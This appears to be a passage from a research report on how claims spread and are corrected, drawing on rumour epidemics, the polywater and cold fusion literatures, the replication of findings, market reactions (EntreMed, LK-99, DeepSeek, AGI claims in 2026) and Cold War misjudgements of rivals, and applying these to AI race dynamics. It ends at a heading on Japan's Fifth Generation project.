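From each fit they calculated how fast people entered the undecided group compared with how fast they left it. This ratio was high for three of the four true stories and low for all four rumours. It was also low for the fourth true story, Michelle Obama's appearance at the 2013 Oscars. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may have discussed it like a rumour because she appeared only by video link. They offered that explanation after seeing the result, and they devised and tested the ratio on the same eight stories, so I'd treat its ability to separate true stories from rumours as a hypothesis. Jin, Wang and colleagues later analysed tweets about Ebola in *Misinformation Propagation in the Age of Twitter* and concluded that rumours can spread just like true news.

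In their analysis of tweets, Jin and colleagues classed all people who had seen a story but not tweeted about it as "sceptics", including those who believed it.

### Epidemics of papers

Scientific journals offer a longer record. According to Ackermann's *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (2006), a 1976 study by Bennion and Neuton found an epidemic pattern of growth in polywater research. Ackermann compared 445 publications on polywater with 1,309 on cold fusion. The table lines up the two literatures by their peak years.

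| Year | Polywater publications (peak 1970) | Cold fusion publications (peak 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the peak | 20 | Not yet announced |
| One year before | 55 | 246 |
| Peak year | 132 | 320 |
| One year after | 129 | 177 |
| Two years after | 56 | 96 |
| Three years after | 13 | 96 |
| Four years after | 5 | 65 |
| Eleven years after | 0 | 20 |

Papers on polywater and cold fusion kept appearing long after serious doubts arose. Chemists found impurities in polywater in March 1970, yet 46% of the publications date from 1971 or later. The US government's panel rejected the evidence for cold fusion in November 1989, and 81% of the publications came after that year. These figures overstate how many scientists still believed the claims, because journals take months to print a paper and the counts include papers that refuted them.

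Polywater research had nearly stopped before its chief advocate conceded in August 1973. Only 13 publications appeared in the whole of that year.

Polywater research grew rapidly only after an American group reported a confirmation in 1969, whereas cold fusion, announced at a press conference, had 246 publications within the year. A trusted confirmation or heavy publicity seems to have mattered more to the timing of this growth than the original experiment did.

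Ackermann tested six signs from earlier work that might distinguish a failed epidemic from ordinary science. Four appeared in both cases: a few founding papers, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, a similar rise and fall in publications, and contributions from several disciplines. Papers did not have more authors than usual. Quick-publication journals were prominent only in the early growth years, and even then more clearly for polywater.

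These measurements would not help much in the first year of a new claim, because the number of papers rises in the same way whether a field is about to collapse or become permanent, as high-temperature superconductivity did. Ackermann defines a failed epidemic by how it ends and did not study a successful one for comparison.

### True and false stories on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the largest study of how truth and falsehood spread online. The researchers took every story that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced it on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, which gave about 126,000 chains of retweets involving some three million people. Each chain starts with one original post, so a story that ten people posted independently has ten chains.

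False stories travelled farther and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet chains for false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood, even after allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. The gap remained after the researchers removed automated accounts, so those accounts were not the cause. It was widest for politics but also held for science.

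Their preferred explanation is novelty. False rumours differed more than true ones from the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise. But if novelty drives sharing, true breakthroughs should benefit too. The finding gives some reason to expect extraordinary claims to spread quickly, but less reason to expect false extraordinary claims to spread faster than true ones.

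Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so the sample leaves out ordinary true news that nobody doubted. Vosoughi and colleagues had students check a second set of 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. True stories were also more likely to start more than 1,000 separate chains, so measuring one chain at a time may understate how far a true story spreads when many people post it independently. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours had more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that sample too small and too early to be decisive.

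Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, narrowed the finding. When they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the differences in pattern disappeared. Stanford News (2021) gives an example: if two stories each reached 100 people, nobody could tell from the retweet pattern which was false. In the model's terms, falsehoods seem to have a higher β but spread by the same mechanism as true stories. A platform or an analyst therefore can't identify a false claim by the shape of its spread.

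### Whether corrections catch up

Attention often fades before a correction could have much effect. *Tracking the Twitter attention around the research efforts on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) followed the ten most tweeted publications on the disease. One of them, a preprint that its authors withdrew, received most of its mentions in the first two days. The other papers followed much the same pattern, so a fall in mentions after a correction does not show that the correction caused it.

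Corrections also seem to reach fewer people. In 60 million tweets from the 2017 French presidential campaign, users shared each false story an average of 27.3 times and each debunking 7.12 times, according to *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*. The list of stories came from one newspaper, *Le Monde*, so the count may have missed debunkings published elsewhere.

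A denial can revive a topic. Tweets about Castro's health rose around 21 October 2012, the day a Venezuelan politician released photographs to show that Castro was well. Many of those tweets presumably passed on the denial.

Scientific claims are usually corrected through failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had collected 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. In a large sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% mentioned the failure.

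Before the replications, researchers bet on which findings would hold up and predicted the results well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they can't tell from their data why the citation gap exists.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful result by comparing 228 papers that failed to replicate with their own earlier citation trends instead of with papers that replicated. After a failed replication, yearly citations were about 14% lower than the trend predicted, and the shortfall grew with time. Other things happening at the same time, such as changing standards in psychology, may have contributed to the decline. This result is compatible with the earlier study's, because a paper can lose some citations and still be cited more than papers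 that replicated. The earlier study may also have been too small to detect the decline. It had 40 papers that failed to replicate, and Clark and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100.

Retraction seems to reduce citations much more than a rival laboratory's failure to get the same result does. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's yearly citations by more than half, though retracted papers still average about two a year. Retracted papers may also have had more obvious faults, so the retraction itself may not account for all of the difference.

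Experiments refuted the LK-99 claim within weeks, although many theoretical papers supported it, according to *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. Popular belief seems to have faded even sooner. In *The Floating Speck That Promised to Change the World*, Wise reports that online enthusiasm ebbed within about a week as no strong confirmation appeared, and that betting markets returned to their earlier pessimism. *Perception and argumentation in the LK-99 superconductivity controversy* (2025) more systematically analyses the sentiment and arguments in news coverage and social media posts.

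Research on the material has nevertheless continued. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) sets aside room-temperature superconductivity and looks for superconductivity at lower temperatures. A magnetic response that at first resembled superconductivity had another cause, which the experiments linked to copper sulphide. A count of LK-99 papers would include this one, although it does not claim that the original announcement was right.

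### How far this carries over to AI

Delays in refuting a claim matter most while the claim is still spreading, and that probably holds for AI as well. An outside test that appears a month after a company's announcement will reach people who have mostly moved on. Ambiguous claims are harder to correct, because there may be no refutation to raise the recovery rate γ. A disputed announcement of AGI could fade from the news as people lost interest, but many of them would still believe it.

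The timescales fit less well, because citation epidemics run over years and retweets over hours, while a laboratory might take weeks to bring forward a release and a government might take months to change its export rules. The Twitter data are also old, as Vosoughi and colleagues' sample ends in 2017, before AI could write convincing posts in bulk.

A larger problem is that these models describe large populations, in which any one person has little effect, while perhaps a few hundred executives, investors and officials make the decisions that speed up an AI race. They will hear of a major claim on the first day, whatever the transmission rate β, and many can ask a specialist before the public debate ends. Wide spread may still affect them indirectly, through worried shareholders or voters, but citation and retweet counts do not show whether any of them changed a plan.

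The number of people who repeat a claim can also be a bad guide to its consequences. Jin and colleagues studied a false report, posted from the Associated Press's hacked account in April 2013, that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Their data set for this rumour was the smallest of eight, with only 791 tweets, though their keyword search must have missed many others. Vosoughi and colleagues cite a figure of $130 billion for the loss in share value that the rumour caused.

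## Market data: how investors reacted before the facts were settled

US share prices recovered within minutes of the false report about the White House because the Associated Press and the president's spokesman denied it almost immediately. Investors who trade on a claim about cancer, superconductors or AI may wait weeks or years for such a clear answer. Their trades still leave a dated record of when they acted and how much money they risked, which citation and retweet counts don't provide.

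### Measuring a reaction

In an event study, the analyst works out what a share would normally have done on the day of the announcement, given the movement of the whole market, and subtracts that from what the share did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

*R* is the share's return (its percentage change in price), and *M* is the market's. β (not the β of the epidemic model) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily drift. Analysts estimate α and β from several months of earlier trading.

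For example, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17.0% on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's new model alarmed investors. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. If α is zero and β is 2, a round figure for a volatile share, Nvidia's normal return was −3.0% and its abnormal return −14.0%. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value that day. On these assumptions, roughly $485 billion of the loss was due to the news and the rest to the market.

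That probably understates Nvidia's abnormal loss. Nvidia made up between 6 and 7% of the index, so its fall accounted for about 1.1 of the index's 1.5 points. The other companies fell by about 0.4% on average. Using 0.4% as the market's fall gives an abnormal return of about −16%, or a loss of some $560 billion. The usual method suits a small company better than one large enough to move the market, and several of the companies most exposed to AI claims are now that large.

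An event study also assumes that the analyst knows when investors learned the news and that nothing else important happened at the same time. In most of the cases below, at least one of these assumptions is false.

### A cancer cure, five months late

On Sunday 3 May 1998 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about two experimental drugs that had made tumours in mice disappear. Shares in EntreMed, the small Maryland company developing them, had closed at $12.06 the previous Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81. CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) reported a 330% gain that added $509 million to the company's value, along with experts' warnings that the drugs might not work in people. Adjusting for the overall market's movement would barely change a rise of that size.

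The article contained almost nothing new. *Nature* had published the mouse results in November 1997, and newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had covered them. EntreMed's finance chief attributed the jump to the article, not to any new finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. The shares had risen 28% to $15.25 when the *Nature* paper appeared, but by May they had fallen back to about their earlier price. Investors reacted to the same result twice, and far more strongly the second time.

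The shares closed above $30 for the next three weeks. If prices responded only to new information, the gain should have disappeared once traders noticed how old the story was. That November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the mouse results, and the shares dropped 24% in a day. They still closed near $25, twice their price before the original story.

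A front-page story might justify part of the rise, because fame can help a company raise money and attract partners, but it could hardly justify a quadrupling. If publicity can bring a company money when the evidence has not changed, a premature AI claim might help to finance a race.

### The LK-99 trade

The start-up behind LK-99 had no listed shares in July 2023, so traders in Seoul bought shares in companies with some connection to superconductors, including Sunam, which makes superconducting wire, and Duksung, which makes synthetic leather. Several of these shares repeatedly hit the South Korean exchange's 30% limit on daily price moves, and Sunam's share price had roughly tripled by 3 August. In New York, shares in American Superconductor, a power-equipment company, rose about 60% on 1 August.

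Sunam said it had no dealings with the LK-99 researchers. The Korea Exchange placed several of the shares on its warning list, which allows it to halt trading if a price keeps climbing, and suspended trading in Sunam for a day. The rally resumed afterwards.

On 7 August the Condensed Matter Theory Center at the University of Maryland, which had been commenting publicly on the replication attempts, posted that "the game is over" and that LK-99 was not a superconductor. By the end of the next trading day in Seoul, several of the favoured shares had lost more than a fifth of their value. Investors had begun buying within days of the preprints, but they sold only after a respected group had rejected the claim, about a week before *Nature* reported that the matter was settled.

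Investors can bid up a company's share price even if they think the claim is probably false. Suppose the company would be worth fifty times as much if the claim were true, and the same as before if it were false. Paying double the old price then makes sense for anyone who thinks the claim has at least a one in forty-nine chance of being true, or about 2%. This reasoning applies only to companies that would gain from the discovery. Sunam's wire has to be kept very cold, so a cheap room-temperature superconductor might have made it obsolete.

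Some trading also continued after specialists had dismissed LK-99 in August 2023. Shinsung Delta Tech, an appliance-parts maker, held an indirect stake in the start-up behind the material. Six months later, in February 2024, Shinsung's shares traded at roughly ten times their July 2023 price. Some of the original researchers were about to present a related material at a physics conference, and traders were apparently betting on the announcement.

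### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The figure that alarmed Nvidia's shareholders was $5.576 million, the training cost given in the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late December 2024. It was the cost of 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

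On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. Many readers took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of matching the best American models, and compared it with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive had given for GPT-4. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that one of his company's recent models had cost a few tens of millions to train, and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. Anthropic was a competitor and wanted stricter export controls, but its comparison was fairer. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training for R1 had cost $294,000.

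The claim seems to have been accurate about what it covered. People misread it, although the original document already contained the correction.

The timing resembles EntreMed's. The cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, and Nvidia's shares had risen on the first two trading days after R1's release. Over the weekend of 25 January, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the sell-off came on Monday. Nvidia's loss of market value that day was the largest by any company up to then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

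Investors also disagreed about whether the news was bad for Nvidia. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell less. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued that cheaper AI would raise total use, in which case Nvidia might sell more. Nvidia's shares rebounded 8.9% on the Tuesday.

Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the sell-off, and members of Congress pressed for tighter limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. Calls for such limits predated DeepSeek, so the episode probably strengthened an existing campaign.

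Nvidia's share price did not return to its pre-shock level until June 2025. New US tariffs pushed the whole market down in April, so the delay does not measure how long investors took to understand the cost figure. In October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

AI spending did not fall after the sell-off. Within two weeks, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had told investors to expect combined capital spending of up to $320 billion in 2025, compared with about $230 billion in 2024. Much of that planning predated R1. If investors had been right that Monday that fewer chips would be needed, these companies would have been the first to cut back, because they knew their own computing needs far better than investors did.

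### Bond yields around model releases

Because a single episode can mislead, economists have also used government bonds to look for a pattern across many AI announcements. A bond makes fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise.

In standard theory, news that AI will speed up growth should raise real yields (yields after inflation), because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Fear of human extinction should also raise them, because there is less point in saving for a future nobody may see. Greater uncertainty about the future should lower them by encouraging people to save.

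Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US yields fell after major AI model releases. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At some maturities, yields dropped by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. A drop of a tenth of a point raises the price of a bond with a single payment twenty years away by about 2%.

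To find out whether chance could produce such a drop, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and repeated the calculation. In a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, they put the probability of a result this extreme at about 4%, after allowing for the number of bonds they had tested. In a window of 30 days either side, it was 13%. A second test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. The result is reasonably strong for the shorter window but could well be chance for the longer one.

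They then sorted the releases by the information each seemed to carry, using Metaculus, a public forecasting site where users predict when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved closer around roughly 17 releases and further away around roughly 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 (p = 0.007 in the short window). Coincidence is a less plausible explanation for this split than for the overall fall.

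Some release dates in the sample still overlap with other market events. GPT-4 appeared on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and sent investors into safe bonds. The pattern holds when any single release date is removed, but it loses statistical significance when certain sets of two or three are removed. Andrews and Farboodi had found the same direction in an earlier version that used only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases served as a partial test on new data.

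Yields begin to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, so the public announcement cannot have caused the early part of the decline. Outside testers sometimes have a model early, and word may leak.

It is unclear why yields fell. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or abundance so complete that money stops mattering. Other economists interpret the same data more optimistically. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy households, whose high savings push yields down. Or good news about AI may make the US government more likely to pay its debts comfortably, which makes its bonds more attractive. In the newsletter post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive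 Bet on AI*, thetwocents and the economists Howard Kung and James Paron also doubt that investors were lowering their growth expectations.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), a later event study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, whose weights the developer published. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely. If so, investors' reactions depend on who will own the technology as well as on how capable it is.

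Over the same 30 releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear movement beyond their usual trend. The DeepSeek sell-off was therefore far from typical of how AI suppliers' shares react to a new model.

### Prices around the AGI claims of September 2026

The claims of early September 2026 more closely resemble a disputed announcement of AGI. OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on social media that AGI had arrived. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) dates Huang's post to the holiday weekend ending Monday 7 September, when US markets were shut.

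Shares were already rising before either claim. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/2/2026* (2026) reported a gain led by big technology companies on 2 September. Closing levels for the next three trading days come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 1.1% as All Three Major Indexes Rally Together* (2026) and the outlet's reports of 4 and 8 September.

| Trading day | S&P 500 close | Change | What else moved prices |
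|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 3 September | 7,749.81 | +1.1% | Bond yields eased; a Federal Reserve governor hinted at no rate rise |
| Friday 4 September | 7,717.87 | −0.4% | Investors sold mainly older industrial companies |
| Tuesday 8 September | 7,675.28 | −0.6% | Oil rose to about $98 a barrel amid the war with Iran |

The index closed on 8 September about 0.1% above its 2 September close, having lost nearly all of its 3 September gain in two trading days.

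Nvidia rose 1.8% on 3 September, according to the Associated Press' *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (2026). With the β of 2 used earlier, the market's 1.1% gain would normally bring a 2.2% gain for Nvidia, so the abnormal return was about −0.4%, well within normal daily variation for such a share. Nvidia also announced that day that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $13 billion, which could explain even this small difference.

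On 8 September, the first New York trading day after Huang's post, the Nasdaq fell 0.3% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.2%. WGAU's *Oil prices keep rising and weigh on Wall Street* (2026) attributed the declines to oil, inflation and a likely rate rise the following week. Two days later the S&P 500 fell for a fourth session in a row, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) also cited oil.

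Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that economists would look at real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect explosive growth. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.79% on 2 September, 4.77% the next day and 4.79% on 8 September. An optimist might credit AI for the rise from 4.20% early in the year, but consumer prices were rising by more than 3% a year, and fear of inflation raises these yields even if expected growth doesn't change.

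Investors may have ignored the claims because they did not believe them, or because they already expected AI to advance quickly and had priced that in long before anyone used the word AGI. The word may also have given them no information about future profits. Share prices offer some support for this last explanation, since they did move on news about sales over the same days. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, lost 2.7% on 3 September when its revenue forecast disappointed investors, and Qualcomm gained 3.2% on the 8th after a data-centre deal with Amazon. The following week, US shares fell amid talk of a slowdown in AI, according to China Daily's *US stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

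### Fast judges or a source of capital

One view of these episodes is that investors judge claims quickly, because they stand to lose money if they are wrong and people with special knowledge can profit by trading on it. The recovery from the White House hoax fits this view, as do researchers' successful bets on which psychology and economics findings would replicate. The collapse of the LK-99 shares fits it partly.

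Those researchers, however, were betting on a specific question that somebody was going to answer. Shares don't pay out according to whether a scientific claim is true. Sunam's price depended on what LK-99 might do for the company and, in the short run, on what other traders would pay the next week. With an ambiguous claim, such as a claim to have achieved AGI, a trader can't profit from being right about the claim, only from guessing how others will react or what the system will earn.

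Investors have also been slow to notice important information. In the EntreMed and DeepSeek cases, they reacted after publicity drew attention to information that had been public for weeks or months. They then traded quickly, and prices moved further than the information seemed to justify. In these cases, a sharp price move is better evidence that a claim has become well known than that it is true.

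Markets may also turn a claim into money for racing, though none of the cases here documents this. A rising share price does not in itself fund a company, because most trades pass money from one investor to another. The company gets new capital when it sells new shares, borrows on better terms or wins a larger budget from its owners. A claim could plausibly help it do so, particularly if it is a start-up raising billions from private investors on promises of what it will build. EntreMed and the Korean companies rose in market value, but the evidence does not show whether they used the higher valuations to raise capital.

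DeepSeek is the best test of the reverse effect, in which falling share prices deprive an AI race of funds. That didn't happen, because the large American companies could pay for data centres mostly out of profits. In March 2025, two months after the shock, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. The fall in Nvidia's shares may instead have encouraged escalation by turning a technical report into a political event. The president first spoke about R1 a week after its release, on the day Nvidia lost half a trillion dollars in market value. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because politicians were noticing the app's sudden popularity at the same time.

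Prices also leave out most of what matters to a race. They combine the chance that a claim is true with its effect on profits if true, so a 2% chance of a huge gain can move a share as much as a near-certain modest one. They reflect the views of traders, but a rival laboratory's managers may know much more, or be more frightened, and may never trade. DeepSeek had no listed shares, and the reaction fell on the shares of one of its suppliers. A laboratory can also bring forward a release or shorten its safety tests without telling shareholders, so the flat market of September 2026 does not show whether a competitor did so that week.

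## Historical records: how governments acted on mistaken beliefs about a rival

Unlike share prices, government archives can show why people acted as well as what they did. In the four main cases, governments spent more, or pressed on with a weapon, at least partly because they overestimated another country's progress. The overestimates had different origins. Argentina announced a success it had not achieved. Germany announced nothing, but the Allies feared it had made great progress. The Soviet leader boasted of missiles he did not have. Japan published a research plan, and Western advocates treated its goals as a forecast.

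### Argentina's fusion claim, 1951

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón told reporters in Buenos Aires that Argentina had carried out controlled thermonuclear experiments. The claim was based on the work of Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist with a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake. Perón said Argentines would one day buy energy in containers the size of a milk bottle. Richter explained how he had measured the reaction's temperature but did not give the figure.

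Few physicists believed him. More than two weeks later, physicists were still calling the discovery "the baloney bomb", according to Time's *Energy of the Pampas*. Hans Thirring, a physicist in Vienna, put the odds at 99 to 1 that it existed only in the mind of a crank or a fraud.

The announcement nevertheless led to action in Washington and Moscow within seven weeks. Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, heard about it just before a skiing holiday in Colorado. He concluded that Richter's apparatus could not heat the gas enough, and began to wonder what could. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38 and The Ultimate Energy Source* (1980) reports that he worked out on a ski lift how magnetic fields might hold the hot gas. On 11 May he described the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran US nuclear work, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Origins of U.S.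 International Fusion Collaborations*. The commission gave him $50,000. It turned down James Tuck, a Los Alamos physicist with a competing design, but the director of Los Alamos then found Tuck the same sum.

The Soviet decision is easier to follow, because *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reconstructs it almost week by week. In July 1950 Oleg Lavrentiev, a Red Army sergeant stationed on Sakhalin, wrote to Moscow with a scheme for fusion power. Andrei Sakharov reviewed the letter and thought of using magnetic fields instead of Lavrentiev's electrically charged grids. By February 1951 a draft government resolution had reached Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the atomic programme. On 5 April Stalin approved an order for a laboratory-scale model, but he had not yet signed the main resolution. In mid-April the minister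 for the electrical industry burst into the office of Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, waving a magazine report of Richter's success. Kurchatov told Beria, who called an urgent meeting. Stalin signed the resolution on 5 May, six weeks after Perón's announcement.

Both governments had military reasons to hurry. Sakharov calculated that a fusion reactor could make up to 100 grams a day of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons, and neither government wanted the other to build one first.

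Perón sent a commission to the island in September 1952. One member, the physicist José Balseiro, noticed that Richter's radiation detectors jumped whenever the electric arc fired, even with no fuel in the chamber. The commission's own detectors barely responded. Soldiers occupied the site on 22 November, twenty months after the announcement. Physics Today, citing a newspaper, reported that all 300 workers had lost their jobs.

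Neither superpower cancelled its programme. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, specialists soon found the Argentine results spurious, but the commission went on to fund experiments at Los Alamos, Livermore and Princeton. Spitzer's last machine cost $36 million, 720 times his first grant. There was little reason to stop, since Spitzer's idea did not depend on Richter's. *Proyecto Huemul*, published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, treats the episode as the start of serious fusion research.

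Almost nobody who acted on Perón's fusion claim needed to believe it. Spitzer rejected it, and Soviet physicists already had a plan, but the announcement got the attention of officials who could approve their work. A false AGI claim might similarly help people in a government or company who already want to develop AI faster, even if the specialists around them are unimpressed.

### The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

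The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. According to HistoryNet, the Allies also knew that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the Americans and had rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, was working for the German government. Those most worried included Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, according to the Nuclear Museum. All three had left Europe as fascism spread.

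On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. In it Einstein made fairly modest requests, such as contact between the government and physicists, a supply of uranium and money for experiments. On 9 October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, Roosevelt approved a full effort to develop one. That effort became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races and AI.

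Germany had already dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb by the time the Manhattan Project was running at full scale. In June 1942, German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German research continued on a small scale.

The Allies learned that Germany had no atomic bomb from the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the advancing armies in search of German scientists and their papers. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read documents found at the University of Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* includes a passage in which Goudsmit later called the evidence "irrefutable".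 Preston (2017) dates Allied certainty to shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Both dates are defensible, because the papers convinced Goudsmit but his superiors wanted to see the laboratories and question the physicists, and the team reached them only in April.

Even the later date came before the first test of the American bomb, on 16 July 1945. Goudsmit remembered telling an army officer in late 1944 that it was good the United States would not need to use its own bomb. The officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining was gone. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president to restrict the bomb's use against Japan. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

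Before the American bomb was ready, the Manhattan Project's leaders learned that Germany was not close to building one, but this changed very little. By then the project had a second purpose, a workforce of more than 100,000 and commanders who would have to explain two billion dollars of spending. A planning committee had discussed a Japanese naval base as a possible target as early as May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan.

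*Are you really in a race?* concludes that fear of Hitler may have made nuclear weapons arrive about a decade earlier. That is a guess about a world without the war, and the essay offers no way to test it. The narrower claim, that Allied scientists would not have pushed so hard without that fear, rests on what Szilard and others said about their motives and is much harder to dispute.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

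In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, and the Americans had not yet matched either. But the Americans misjudged how many Soviet missiles would follow.

On 7 November 1957 a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report, known as the Gaither Report after the committee's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most US bombers on the ground, and it called for 600 American ICBMs instead of the planned 80, along with fallout shelters costing about $25 billion. A month later US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of fielding its first few.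 The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

The belief was strongest in the Air Force and at RAND, which advised it. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND. In his memoir, which *Are you really in a race?* draws on, he recalls working 70-hour weeks and not joining RAND's generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

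Eisenhower was more sceptical. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had revealed no large missile force, but he could not say so in public without admitting to the flights. In January 1958 he asked Congress for more than a billion extra dollars, but he refused most of the Gaither committee's recommendations. John F. Kennedy then campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the missile gap.

Satellite photographs ended the argument over how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that it had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. Their next estimate, dated 21 September 1961 and since declassified, cut the number to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg remembered the September figure as four missiles at a single site, against about 40 American ones, and later Russian evidence suggests that the true number was close to four. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary,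 made the American lead public on 21 October.

The American build-up continued after the September 1961 estimate. Kennedy had asked Congress that March to speed up the building of missile submarines and to double the capacity for making Minuteman, a new ICBM. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them, as well as 54 larger missiles and 41 submarines. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in a speech that the country had more nuclear weapons than it had planned or needed. He said it would not have built so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He defended the original decision as a sensible precaution, because in 1961 the Soviet Union could have expanded its force quickly.

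McNamara's account is more convincing than the claim in *Are you really in a race?* that fear of a missile gap brought US missiles forward by about five years. Eisenhower had given ICBM development the highest priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither report. The fear probably led the United States to build a larger force, and to build it sooner, but the country would have had ICBMs anyway.

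On 17 October 1961, before Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev announced the test of the largest bomb ever exploded, although the essay also suggests that the test, on 30 October, was his answer to the speech. The link to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is stronger. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from home. His bluff had helped prompt the Americans to build a real lead, and he took a great risk to reduce it.

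### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982

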